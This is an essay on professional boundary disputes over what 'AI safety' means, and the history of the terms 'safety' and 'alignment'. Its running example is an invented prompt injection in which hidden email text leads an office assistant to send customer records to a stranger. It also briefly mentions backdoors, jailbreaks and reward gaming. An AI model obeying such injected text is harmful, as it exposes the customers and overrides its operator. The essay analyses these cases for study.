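# Who decides what counts as AI safety: disputes between alignment researchers, safety engineers and security engineers

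## What is a boundary dispute between groups of experts?

A boundary dispute is an argument between groups of experts about where one group's work ends and another's begins. AI safety, the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence, has such disputes because several groups trained in different fields do it. They disagree about what the name covers, which problems belong to whom and whose methods deserve trust. Sociologists studied similar disputes among scientists, doctors, lawyers and clergy well before there were any about AI.

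Three groups do most of the arguing. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals and values that their designers or users intend. They mostly work on the model itself, by training it and testing its behaviour. System safety engineers, whose discipline is older, find and control hazards in whole systems such as aircraft, reactors and medical devices. Security engineers protect systems against people or programs that try to break or misuse them. A fourth group, researchers in AI ethics, studies harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody can be held accountable. Some people belong to two of these groups.

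### The office assistant and the email

Suppose a company gives its staff an office assistant that uses a language model to read their email, look things up in the customer database and send replies. A stranger sends an email that looks like a query about an invoice, but it also contains instructions in white text on a white background for any AI system reading it to collect the customer records and send them to an outside address. The assistant sends them. Security engineers use the term prompt injection for instructions hidden in material a model reads, which it then follows against its user's or operator's wishes.

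This invented example illustrates the basic terms. Harm is damage to people or to things they value. Here it falls on the customers, whose details a stranger now has. A hazard is a condition that can lead a system to cause harm. The assistant could access the records and send email anywhere with nobody checking, and that hazard existed from the day the company installed it, before any attack. A threat is a possible event, usually an attack, that could damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability (let out its secrets, corrupt its data or stop it working). Here the threat is that somebody sends an email like the one in the example. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker can exploit, in this case the assistant's failure to tell its operator's instructions from text in incoming email. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be.

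These words come from different trades. Safety engineers talk about hazards, security engineers about threats and vulnerabilities, and the choice of word already tilts the listener towards a cure. Someone who hears "hazard" thinks about redesigning the system, while "vulnerability" brings an adversary into the room, and whether a flaw needs an adversary at all is something the groups dispute. A member of each group, called in that morning, would probably say something like this:

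| Group | Diagnosis | Remedy | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | The model obeyed a stranger instead of its operator | Train it to treat the text of emails as information, never as orders | Whether the assistant needed access to the records in the first place |
| System safety engineering | One wrong action could cause a serious loss, with no check in between | Require a person's approval for bulk exports; remove powers the job does not need | An opponent who studies the checks and works around them |
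| Security engineering | Untrusted text reached a program with access to secrets and a way to send them out | Cut permissions, block unknown recipients, monitor outgoing mail | The day the assistant sends the records to the wrong person by mistake |
| AI ethics | The company exposed people who had no say in the arrangement | Keep fewer records, tell the customers, name someone who must answer to them | How the email took control of the assistant |

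The table exaggerates the differences between the groups. A competent security engineer knows that programs fail without any help from attackers, and plenty of alignment researchers would remove the database access that same morning. The safety engineer and the security engineer also agree on much of the remedy, since both want to narrow what the assistant can do. But remedies cost money, and someone has to be responsible for them. If the company will pay for only one this quarter, it matters a good deal which group's description of the morning prevails, because the company will probably neglect whatever is in that group's last column.

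### Boundary-work

Philosophers had long looked for the property that separates science from everything else. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, instead studied how scientists draw the line in practice when they speak to the public and to politicians. He called this boundary-work. Scientists select certain characteristics of their methods, values or stock of knowledge and attribute them to science as a whole, creating a social boundary that excludes other activities as "non-science". The term has since spread to other fields of expertise and covers whatever experts say and do to mark some work as inside their field and other work as outside it.

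His most detailed example is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the second half of the nineteenth century. Scientists earned little at the time. Tyndall wanted public money for science and a place for it in education, but he faced two obstacles.

In Victorian Britain, scientists competed for authority with the Church and with engineers and craftsmen. The Church had a say over the school curriculum, and governments also treated it as an authority on nature when they asked it for national days of prayer against cattle plague in 1865 and cholera in 1866. Engineers and craftsmen had given Britain steam engines and telegraphs, and many people believed they had done so without much help from scientists.

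Tyndall described science as useful and empirical when he argued against the Church, but as theoretical and pure when he argued against engineers. He told the Church's side that science was a matter of checking theories against observed facts, and he encouraged a proposal to have the nation pray for one hospital and compare its death rates before and after, though nobody ran the experiment. When he was distinguishing science from engineering, he told a Glasgow audience in 1876 that brewers had learned from long experience which conditions led to success but not why, so they could not explain why a batch went sour. Scientists, in his account, looked for the laws behind the facts for their own sake. When people asked about the practical use of science, he asked them about the practical value of the *Iliad*.

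So Tyndall described science as practical when his rival was a clergyman and as above mere practice when his rival was an engineer. Gieryn does not conclude that Tyndall was a cynic, because science really is both empirical and theoretical, both pure and applied. Both descriptions were honest, and Tyndall's interests explain which one he used on which occasion. This is probably the most useful point in the paper for anyone reading arguments about AI, because it means that boundary-work can consist entirely of true statements and can be recognized by which ones the speaker selects.

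An expert's claim to authority can also fail. From 1866 Tyndall advised the Board of Trade on lighting Britain's lighthouses. He wanted more fundamental research, while the engineers were content with what they knew. The Board sided with the engineers, and Tyndall resigned in protest in 1882.

Gieryn names three situations in which experts are likely to use boundary-work. Tyndall's campaign is an example of one of these, expansion, in which a group wants authority over a field that others control and emphasises its differences from them in ways that favour itself.

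In a second kind of case, a group keeps authority to itself by excluding rivals who claim to belong to the same field. Anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh did this to the phrenologists, who judged people's characters from the bumps on their skulls. The anatomists argued that phrenology was too vague to test and that only trained specialists could judge it. George Combe, the best-known phrenologist in the city, answered that anyone could check its claims by observing nature. But the university refused him its chair of Logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Some phrenological ideas still passed into respectable physiological psychology, so a discipline can adopt ideas from people it excludes.

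The remaining situation is the defence of autonomy, where experts protect their freedom from outside control by blaming bad consequences on other causes. In 1982, officials in the Reagan administration worried that the Soviet Union was using openly published American science to build weapons. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences replied that basic research in universities had contributed very little to the leak, and blamed equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade. When the subject was funding, however, the same panel reminded the government that American technology depends on basic research, a connection it had played down when arguing against restrictions.

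All three moves could easily follow the office assistant's mistake, and each of the people making them may be right. An alignment researcher might argue that every prompt injection is fundamentally a model failing to do what its operator intended, which would bring a large part of AI security into alignment research. A security engineer might dismiss the model developer's tests as amateur work because the testers never specified an attacker. The developer might say that the model behaved as documented and that the fault lies with the company that connected it to a customer database.

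### Jurisdiction and settlements

Gieryn writes mostly about talk, whereas Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), starts from work and asks who gets to do it. His central term is jurisdiction, a profession's accepted claim to diagnose and treat a kind of problem. Diagnosis sorts a messy situation into a category the profession knows and discards the details that don't fit. Treatment is the action that follows. Inference comes between the two and is the reasoning an expert needs when the diagnosis alone doesn't settle the treatment. For the office assistant, "prompt injection" is a diagnosis and narrower permissions are a treatment, and the engineer uses inference to work out which permissions the assistant can lose and still be useful.

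Professions make these claims in the law, in public opinion and in the workplace, according to *Evolving academic library specialities* (Cox and Corrall, 2013), which applies the theory to librarians. A group can win in one arena and lose in another. After the leak, for example, a regulator might require a security audit, newspapers might report that an AI had gone rogue, and the person who gets the call might be whoever set up the assistant.

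*Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship* (Abbott, 1998) describes a series of such contests in the United States. Psychiatrists began in mental hospitals. In the first twenty years of the twentieth century they moved out of the hospitals and displaced the neurologists, who had until then been more or less in charge of the people we would now call neurotic. Psychiatrists also moved into criminal justice, and some of them wanted to turn the whole system into a mental health service.

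Abbott describes the professions as a world "of pushing and shoving". As their traditional work shrank, the clergy went into social welfare and helped to create the profession of social work, which then rejected them as amateurs. They also began counselling people about their personal troubles, where they met psychiatrists and social workers. The psychiatrists had recently defeated the neurologists, and the social workers had tired of casework and were following the psychiatrists towards individual analysis.

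Unhappy people could take the same complaint to a minister, a neurologist or a psychiatrist, and each would classify it and respond to it differently. The complaint itself did not determine which profession handled it. The leaked customer records can likewise be described in competing ways.

These disputes end in settlements, which are temporary. One group may take over the work entirely, as psychiatrists did from neurologists. Cox and Corrall mention two milder outcomes, in which one group becomes subordinate to the other or the two split the work. A group may also keep only a right to advise, or each group may serve different clients. American accountants fought fiercely with lawyers over who could advise people on the new income tax, a dispute that Abbott says ended in a draw in the 1920s. The accountants were also fighting engineers for control of large manufacturing companies, but both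 groups lost to people in sales.

That last outcome matters here because it is possible that neither the alignment researchers nor the security engineers will win. Abbott points out that expertise is found in organisations as well as in professions, and that people outside those professions often control the organisations. At the company with the office assistant, a product manager who belongs to none of the four groups and has to meet a launch date may well decide whether to retrain the model or cut its permissions.

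### Working together without agreeing

Experts who disagree still have to share buildings, data and deadlines. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines how the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley managed this between 1907 and 1939. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for a theory of how changing environments drive natural selection. Its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted a record of California's wildlife before it disappeared. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and cared about conservation. The trappers wanted money, and Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to stop them hitting the animals on the head and breaking the skulls.

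The groups involved in the museum never agreed on what it was for, but they still worked together successfully. Star and Griesemer attribute this to standardised methods and what they call boundary objects. The methods meant that everyone could follow Grinnell's rules on labelling a specimen without holding any opinion on evolution. A boundary object is a thing or idea that several groups use together while each understands it in its own way. It has to be flexible enough to serve each group's needs and consistent enough that they can all recognise it as the same thing.

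Star and Griesemer's clearest example is maps of California. The collectors' maps showed campsites and trails, while the biologists' maps had the same outline but were shaded to show abstract ecological "life zones". Besides shared outlines, Star and Griesemer describe repositories, such as a museum collection that everyone borrows from for their own purposes; ideal types, such as the idea of a species, which are useful because they are a bit vague; and standard forms, such as the sheet a collector filled in for each animal.

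An incident report on the leak could serve the same purpose. It records what the assistant read, what it did and when. The alignment researcher reads it to find out why the model treated an email as an order, the safety engineer looks for the missing check, the security engineer traces how the email got in and the records got out, and the ethicist counts the people whose records were leaked. They can all use the report without agreeing on what sort of failure it describes. The phrase "AI safety" may itself work somewhat like this, as an ideal type loose enough for every group to use in its grant applications.

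Such objects favor some groups over others, though. Grinnell's authority came partly from everyone else having to collect his way. If the incident form has a box for the attacker's identity and none for the model's training, it favors the security engineers' explanation of incidents before anybody fills it in.

### What these ideas cannot settle

We can't use either theory to determine who is right. Gieryn can explain why Tyndall called science empirical on one day and theoretical on another, but the explanation would be the same if Tyndall had been mistaken about brewing. In a later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998), Gieryn finds no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from non-science after centuries of dispute. "AI safety" may well have no fixed essence either. But there is still a correct answer to whether a given remedy stops a given email, whatever anyone calls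 the remedy.

Abbott also based his theory on occupations rather unlike AI research. The encyclopedia article *Medical Personnel* explains that the state grants doctors their monopoly, in forms that vary by country, whereas alignment researchers need no licence. This probably makes the legal arena weaker for AI and the workplace more important, and it should make settlements easier to overturn. The difference weakens the theory less than it seems to, since Abbott argues that licensing cannot protect an occupation once new knowledge transforms its work or another group takes part of it away. His example is American doctors, most of whom had become salaried employees by the 1990s, with insurers and governments setting their fees.

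A more awkward objection is that the theory leads its users to see competition everywhere. Cox and Corrall suspect that this preoccupation is a product of the 1980s, and they note that, from Abbott's perspective, talk of collaboration usually disguises a claim to territory. If cooperation and conflict both count as evidence of rivalry, the theory cannot be tested. Cox and Corrall also note that people in workplaces do many of each other's tasks. Position papers and official statements show little of this, so a study that relies on documents will tend to make the groups look further apart than they are in daily work.

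The groups may also disagree simply because they have noticed different things. Suppose the alignment researcher retrains the assistant until it ignores 99 booby-trapped emails out of 100. That might be good enough if such emails arrived rarely and by accident, but an attacker can send 300 of them. If each has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and a real attacker would improve on that by rewording whatever nearly succeeded. A security engineer who refuses to call the retrained model fixed is relying on this arithmetic, though the refusal might look like guarding territory. The alignment researcher can reply, on equally technical grounds, that the assistant still takes orders from strangers after its permissions are cut, and that the company's next product may need those permissions back.

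The best evidence for this technical explanation would be a test that the groups accept in advance and on which they predict different results. The company could run three copies of the assistant, one retrained, one with fewer permissions and one that needs a person's approval for bulk exports. It would send each copy the same mixture of hostile emails and ordinary muddled ones, and count the leaks. If each remedy stops leaks that the others let through, the division between the groups matches a real division in the problem. The technical explanation would also gain support if the group that did worst changed its advice afterwards, whereas a group that redefined "leak" would look more like Tyndall.

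Consistency is easier to check than leaks. If a group defines safety the same way to a funder, a regulator and a rival, even when the definition costs it money or leaves it with the blame, the definition probably reflects something its members have found out. The same is true if the group hands a well-funded problem to another group because that group has better tools for it. If researchers' views about what counts as safety tended to change when they changed employers, that would suggest their definitions serve their interests. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a definition can stay the same for years simply because it remains convenient. The more useful cases are those in which a group's interests changed and its definition could have changed with them.

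## How did several groups come to work under the name AI safety?

The safety engineers, security engineers and alignment researchers who argue over AI safety did not come from one older field. Most of these groups were at work before anybody used the name, each with its own methods and its own idea of the worst case. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) compared AI safety with two neighbouring fields, fair machine learning and the control of robots that work around people, and found that these three also lack a common origin.

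### Separate beginnings

System safety engineering developed in work on aircraft, weapons and nuclear reactors, where waiting for accidents to reveal faults is too dangerous. Safety engineers therefore look for hazards while the design can still change. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) cites a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which found that engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. Safety engineers also have to convince other people that a system is safe, and one way they do this is with a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it is meant partly to let everyone who bears the risk follow the reasoning. The British nuclear industry introduced the safety case more than sixty years ago, according to *Concept Creep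 in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025).

Standards bodies have turned much of this practice into rules. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that people rely on for safety, and some industries have their own versions, such as ISO 26262 for cars. Compliance often serves as evidence that a company has met its legal duties. So safety engineers already had a jurisdiction in Abbott's sense, with some legal backing, before the machines they look after used AI.

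Security engineers assume that someone will attack a system, and much of their work is repair. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the Internet's designers built it as an academic tool with neither safety nor security in mind, and that its defences are still incomplete after decades of patches. Machine learning gave attackers a new kind of target. If a company uses a trained model to detect malware, an attacker can keep altering the malware until the model lets it through. Battista Biggio and colleagues published a study of such evasion attacks in 2013. An attacker can also tamper with the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition lock that works normally except that it opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.

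Alignment research grew out of writing about machines that did not exist yet. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the field's concerns back to Alan Turing. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with to achieve their purposes had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. Later writers worried about machines much more intelligent than any person, and a few small institutes took up the subject, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. In 2021, Dean and colleagues noted that AI safety in this sense still had no conference of its own, though philanthropists concerned with humanity's long-term survival were taking an interest.

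Researchers in AI ethics came to AI safety by another route. Data-mining researchers grew more worried about biased decisions from the mid-2000s, and by the end of the 2010s the field had its own conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

### From accidents to attacks

David Krueger has long worked on the risk that AI could cause human extinction, and he was a founding research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he recalls that people worried about this risk adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015. He thinks they wanted to make it respectable by broadening it to include ordinary problems, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is a paper published in 2016 by six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

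*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It illustrates five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because the quickest route runs through it, or switch off its own vision to avoid seeing any mess. Its owners have time to answer only a few of its questions about what counts as rubbish. While learning, it might try a wet mop on an electrical socket, and after training in an office it might carry its habits onto a factory floor where they are dangerous. In each case, the problem comes from the robot's objective, supervision or training rather than from an attacker.

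Near the end of the paper, Amodei and colleagues list security as a related topic, alongside privacy, fairness and abuse. Only this list separates attacks from accidents, because the paper's definition of an accident is broad enough to include them. It also describes an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The office assistant that sent its customer records to a stranger fits that description.

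The paper also discusses two other communities. One consists of engineers who study systems that act on the physical world, and who had formally verified the American aircraft collision avoidance system. The other is the "futurist community", meaning institutes such as MIRI and FHI. Amodei and colleagues praise the engineers' work and call the futurists' work more philosophical than their own, but say that neither community has focused much on modern machine learning. This was probably fair, and it left the safety of modern machine learning to machine-learning researchers.

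Krueger is recalling other people's motives about ten years later, while Amodei and colleagues give their own reason. They thought that extreme scenarios led to speculative and imprecise discussion, and that researchers could study accidents productively without invoking such scenarios. I see no important conflict between the two accounts, because researchers who want others to take a worry seriously have good reason to state it precisely.

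The accident framing became a standard reference. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) matched three of the problems to real cases and looked for what the framework had missed. Amodei and colleagues sort failures by the step in technical design where something went wrong. A system safety engineer would want to add later steps, such as the decision to connect the office assistant to the customer database.

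In 2021 two of the six authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, published a new list with Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini, who was known partly for breaking neural networks. Its four problems are robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (spotting them), alignment (giving systems the right objectives) and systemic safety (reducing dangers in the settings where people use the systems). Three of the four deal partly with attackers. Robustness includes resisting deliberate manipulation, monitoring includes finding backdoors and catching malicious users, and systemic safety includes using machine learning to defend computers.

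"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) "strongly support[s]" work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy before turning to its own subject. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) uses the same phrase for work on policy, privacy, fairness and ethics. It leaves security off the list because it treats security as part of its own subject.

Hendrycks and colleagues had a good technical reason to include protection against attacks in AI safety. Developers often cannot write down what they want, so they train one network to score behaviour and a second to earn high scores. The second network tends to find behaviour that the first overrates. An attacker looking for inputs that fool a model does much the same thing, so the scoring network needs the same kind of protection even if nobody involved means any harm. This does not fully explain the timing, because Amodei and colleagues had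 already listed systems that game their rewards as a problem and cited research on attacks. The growing use of these systems probably also mattered, and perhaps it helped that one of Hendrycks's co-authors was an expert on attacks.

System safety engineers got a more qualified welcome. Hendrycks and colleagues hold up nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers as models of careful operation, but they doubt that the engineers' methods will carry over to neural networks. They argue that methods for software will not be enough for neural networks, just as methods for electromechanical hardware were not enough for software. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats the argument on the grounds that programmers write the control structure of ordinary software, whereas a neural network learns its own and stores it in numbers that people cannot readily interpret. In Abbott's terms,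 this leaves the safety engineers with something like a right to advise.

### The word "alignment"

In November 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell described what he called the value alignment problem, in a comment that FHI republished. A system that optimises a function of *n* variables, but whose objective depends on only *k* of them, will often push the remaining *n* − *k* variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible even though the machine did exactly what they asked. In a piece for Edge, Russell suggested that a machine might learn the right objective by watching people. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning would learn that its owner wants coffee, without acquiring the same desire.

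Nobody has established who first used the term "AI alignment". In *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a discussion thread, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls Russell suggesting it to the institute in 2014. MIRI still used "Friendly AI" in its draft research agenda on 23 October that year, but had changed this to "aligned AI" by 20 November. But when another contributor later asked Russell, he denied coining the term. A contributor to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* found "value alignment" in a little-cited conference paper from 2002, and says the term really caught on in 2018, when a newsletter and then an online forum took it as their name.

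Bensinger says MIRI dropped the word "value" so that people would not mistake learning values for the whole problem. An early encyclopedia entry, *AI alignment*, applies the term to the entire field, including arguments about how fast an AI might gain in capability. Russell's problem was fairly narrow, but some of the first people to adopt the word already used it broadly, so the usual story that a precise term grew vague as it became popular is only partly right. One participant in *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* blames a community that was bad at defining its terms, and rejects the idea that outsiders corrupted a pure term.

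Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, tried to narrow it again in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). He defines an AI as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, even if it fails. An AI that buys apples because it wrongly believes the operator likes them is still aligned, because the mistake is in its knowledge, not its motives. Christiano argues that the problems he leaves out are less urgent and probably need different techniques. He also leaves out putting an AI "in a really secure box", because that is only a way to cope with an AI that wants the wrong things. A security engineer would use something close to such a box for the office assistant. Christiano's definition also leaves it unclear whether the assistant was misaligned, since it may have mistaken the stranger's instructions for its operator's.

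Christiano had used "alignment" only for what models try to do, but the word's meaning later broadened. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger attributes the change to GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate a word if a user first typed a few examples in the right pattern, but it did not reliably follow plain instructions. Training it to do so turned alignment from a worry about the future into a practical way of making a product. Many researchers then began using the word for getting models to do what people want, which also depends on the models' ability.

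By June 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2025), was inviting papers on alignment that dealt with governance, public participation and malicious users. The programme that followed, AAAI's *AIA track oral talks 1* (2025), includes a session on robustness and security. One talk is about jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and its title uses the phrase "alignment vulnerabilities" for the weaknesses they expose. In 2016 security had been a separate field close to AI safety, but this programme included it within alignment.

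This left people who worried about extinction without a term of their own. In 2020 Andrew Critch and Krueger wrote a research agenda for "existential safety", and *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) welcomed the distinction from safety in general. Burden and colleagues define the term as preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction. Krueger says people who used "existential safety" promoted it to counter the dilution of "AI safety", which had seemed useful a few years before. *Don't call it AI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends going back to "AI safety", arguing that keeping control of AI matters more than aligning it with any particular intention (whether alignment would make a system safe is a separate dispute). When Krueger wrote his thesis in 2021, "alignment" was more closely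 tied to extinction than "safety" was, but more recently a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff".

### Two communities, or one concept that grew?

Francis Rhys Ward worked in a York programme on the safety of autonomous systems, then moved to Imperial College London to study how AI could learn human values. His *A tale of two research communities* (University of York, 2020) describes two groups that use the name "AI safety". Safety engineers set requirements for systems that exist now or will soon, and gather evidence that the systems meet them. The other group, which he calls the AI safety or longtermist community, studies what might happen with AI more intelligent than people. Ward wanted the groups to learn from each other, and offered as common ground the AI company DeepMind's division of the work into specification, robustness and assurance.

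DeepMind's researchers use "assurance" to mean monitoring and controlling a system in operation, while Ward's former colleagues use it to mean the evidence that a system meets its requirements. Ward does not treat security engineers as a separate community, though a year later Hendrycks and colleagues put attackers at the centre of their agenda.

Ward's account suggests that two groups separately adopted the same ordinary English word. Fearnley and Habli think the concept itself has grown. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who found that the meanings of words for harm tend to widen over time. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" referred to deliberate, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. The word crept vertically when people applied it to milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act, and horizontally when they applied it to new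 kinds of behaviour, such as abuse online.

Fearnley and Habli measure creep from the definition common in safety engineering, on which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They chose it because many writers treat AI safety as an extension of safety engineering, standards such as IEC 61508 use a similar definition, and the definition is clear. They find horizontal creep when "AI safety" also covers biased hiring systems and superintelligent machines that escape human control. Vertical creep extends the term to milder harms to health, such as a chatbot making its users anxious or a social media feed lowering their mood.

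They do not say whether widening the concept of safety is progress. They expect risk assessors to consider more of the ways an AI system can hurt someone, and to notice how those harms combine. Safety cases may also improve, because developers can no longer assume that everyone is talking about physical injury and have to say which harms their argument covers. But the wider concept has caused disputes among researchers and may overload the field. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". A loose concept also makes it easier for companies to present a more capable model as a safer one.

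Fearnley and Habli work at York, in the tradition they use as the baseline, and a partnership between the university and the Lloyd's Register Foundation supported their paper. These ties alone don't prove bias, but several of the paper's findings change if we instead use the baseline in Krueger's history, the small community that used the name "AI safety" around 2015.

| Problem | Starting from safety engineering | Starting from "AI safety" around 2015 |
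|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car crashes | Core | Later addition |
| A superintelligent system escapes control | Horizontal creep | Core |
| A hiring system discriminates | Horizontal creep | Later addition |
| A chatbot makes its users anxious | Vertical creep | Later addition |

Discrimination and anxiety are later additions to AI safety in both histories, so the claim that the concept has widened holds either way. But which group came first depends on the history. In the first, extinction researchers joined a field that safety engineers had started, while in the second they started the field themselves and invited the engineers to join.

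The reasons for the first baseline also vary in strength. Its clarity is an advantage regardless of who benefits. The appeal to standards is sound for cars and medical devices, though it relies on the authority that safety engineers already have in law. The claim that AI safety came from safety engineering is the weakest, because some of the writers Fearnley and Habli cite say only that AI safety *should* join it. The baseline has also moved. Fearnley and Habli note that safety engineers increasingly recognise environmental damage as a safety matter, so measured from an earlier starting point, the engineers have widened the meaning of safety too.

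The paper does not try to exclude any group from AI safety, and it warns that holding to the traditional definition could leave serious harms unaddressed. Its larger weakness is that it mostly compares one group's textbook definition with other groups' current usage, which cannot show whether one concept broadened or two separate concepts came to share a name. Following the same people over time helps to settle this. Schulman and Steinhardt co-authored a list that left out attackers in 2016 and one that included them in 2021, so in their case, at least, the boundary did move.

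Neither kind of creep describes this change in the term's meaning, however, because both concern the harm and this change concerned its cause. Safety engineers had always counted harms such as a flood, which is equally bad whether a valve rusted through or an intruder opened it. Hendrycks and colleagues added deliberate attackers, like the intruder, to the causes that machine-learning safety covers.

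## Does making a model do what is intended make it safe?

Most alignment research tries to prevent harm by getting a model to do what somebody intends. Many safety engineers think this is the wrong target, because a machine can do exactly what its owner wants and still hurt people. Heidy Khlaaf, who co-wrote a hazard analysis of code-writing language models in 2022, sets out this objection in detail in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). She thinks AI researchers have mistaken requirements, an ordinary engineering idea, for safety.

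### Khlaaf's argument

Her first premise is that alignment requires a system to meet an intent. She bases this on a definition from a 2021 paper on verifying value alignment, under which an AI system's goals and behaviour must match human values for as long as it operates.

Engineers, she says, already call this a system requirement, which is a statement of what a system must do to satisfy the intent or needs of its stakeholders, the people with an interest in it. Human values are among those needs, so value alignment is one type of system requirement.

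Safety engineers look for harm that a system could do even while it meets its requirements, then add functions that make the harm rarer or less severe. Khlaaf concludes that alignment is not sufficient for safety and should not be counted as part of it.

She illustrates this with two requirements for a driverless car. The system requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane for its next turn. The safety requirement forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if doing so would make any other road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

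Suppose the car is travelling at 7 metres per second (25 km/h) and needs to move left, where a van is coming up behind at a legal 13 metres per second (47 km/h). The car pulls out 10 metres ahead of the van. The van is closing at 6 metres per second, so if its driver takes one second to react, only 4 metres are left to brake in. That requires braking at 6² ÷ (2 × 4) = 4.5 metres per second squared, more than twice the limit of 2. With a gap of 15 metres, the same driver could stay within the limit. The car still met its system requirement by pulling out at 10 metres, and its passenger made the turn.

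Both rules are requirements, and the manufacturer presumably intends the car to obey both. But engineers arrive at the first by asking what the passenger wants, and at the second by asking who could get hurt if the passenger gets what they want. The van driver is not a customer, so a designer who asks only what customers want may never think of the van.

The argument depends on real cases in which a system does what people intended and still causes harm. Terren (2025) gives two in *Beyond Safe Models*. Social media recommendation systems hold users' attention, as their builders intended, and this amplifies polarisation and misinformation. A hiring tool ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges because it had learned from past hiring decisions. But alignment researchers could claim both as alignment problems. The employer presumably wanted good staff and got a tool that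 copied old prejudices, which is close to the problem Russell described in 2014.

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology points out that people with malicious intent can use an accurate face-recognition system to marginalise a group. The system then does what its operator intends, which is to cause harm. If alignment means serving the operator's intent, this case shows that alignment does not guarantee safety.

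Khlaaf's other conclusion, that alignment isn't part of safety at all, is weaker. Her own account of safety covers harm from a system failing to do what was intended, as well as harm from the intent itself. If the car misreads the lane markings and drifts into the van, better alignment might have prevented the crash. As *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes, safety engineers already accept that giving a system the wrong goal is a hazard. Alignment and safety seem to overlap only partly, since some alignment work is unrelated to harm, such as getting a translation app to pick the right word for "apple", and safety also includes work that doesn't concern anyone's intent.

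### Stating the conditions of use

Khlaaf's remedy, the operational design domain, comes from the driverless car industry. It is a stated range of conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. If a car's domain is highways in clear weather, evidence that it is safe there does not show whether it is safe on city streets or in snow. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models have no such domain, so assessors could never list all their possible uses, and therefore all their risks. She contrasts this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than trying to certify vehicles in general.

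Her version for AI has five categories: the field of use, the people involved, the route by which harm arises, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and assets such as data. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data did not properly represent darker skin. The field is health, the route is the training data, the characteristic is race, and the harm is a cancer the classifier misses. She rates the severity as critical and the frequency as probable. The developers would then make changes and rate the hazard again until no undesirable risk remained.

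The company with the office assistant could also have written a domain, for example by allowing the assistant to read invoices and reply to known suppliers but not to access customer records. The assistant would then have had access to nothing worth stealing when the stranger's email arrived, but it would also have been unable to do much of the work the company bought it for.

The method also takes a lot of work. Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use, and wants assessors to consider how the categories combine, even where they see no risk. Her sample lists contain 17 fields and 19 protected characteristics, which make 323 pairs even without the other three categories. Assessors could dismiss many pairs quickly, but a company selling one model to thousands of businesses could not do the work alone, and most of its customers had no part in building the model.

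Khlaaf also concedes that estimating how often AI systems will fail is an open problem, because the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. So the frequency in each rating is partly a guess. Even without good estimates, a written domain is useful after an accident, because it shows whether somebody was using the system in conditions its developers had never said it could handle.

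### Can a general-purpose model be safe?

Dobbe goes further than Khlaaf. In January 2025, 96 experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI. Dobbe (2025) responded a week later with *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, shortly before a summit of governments in Paris.

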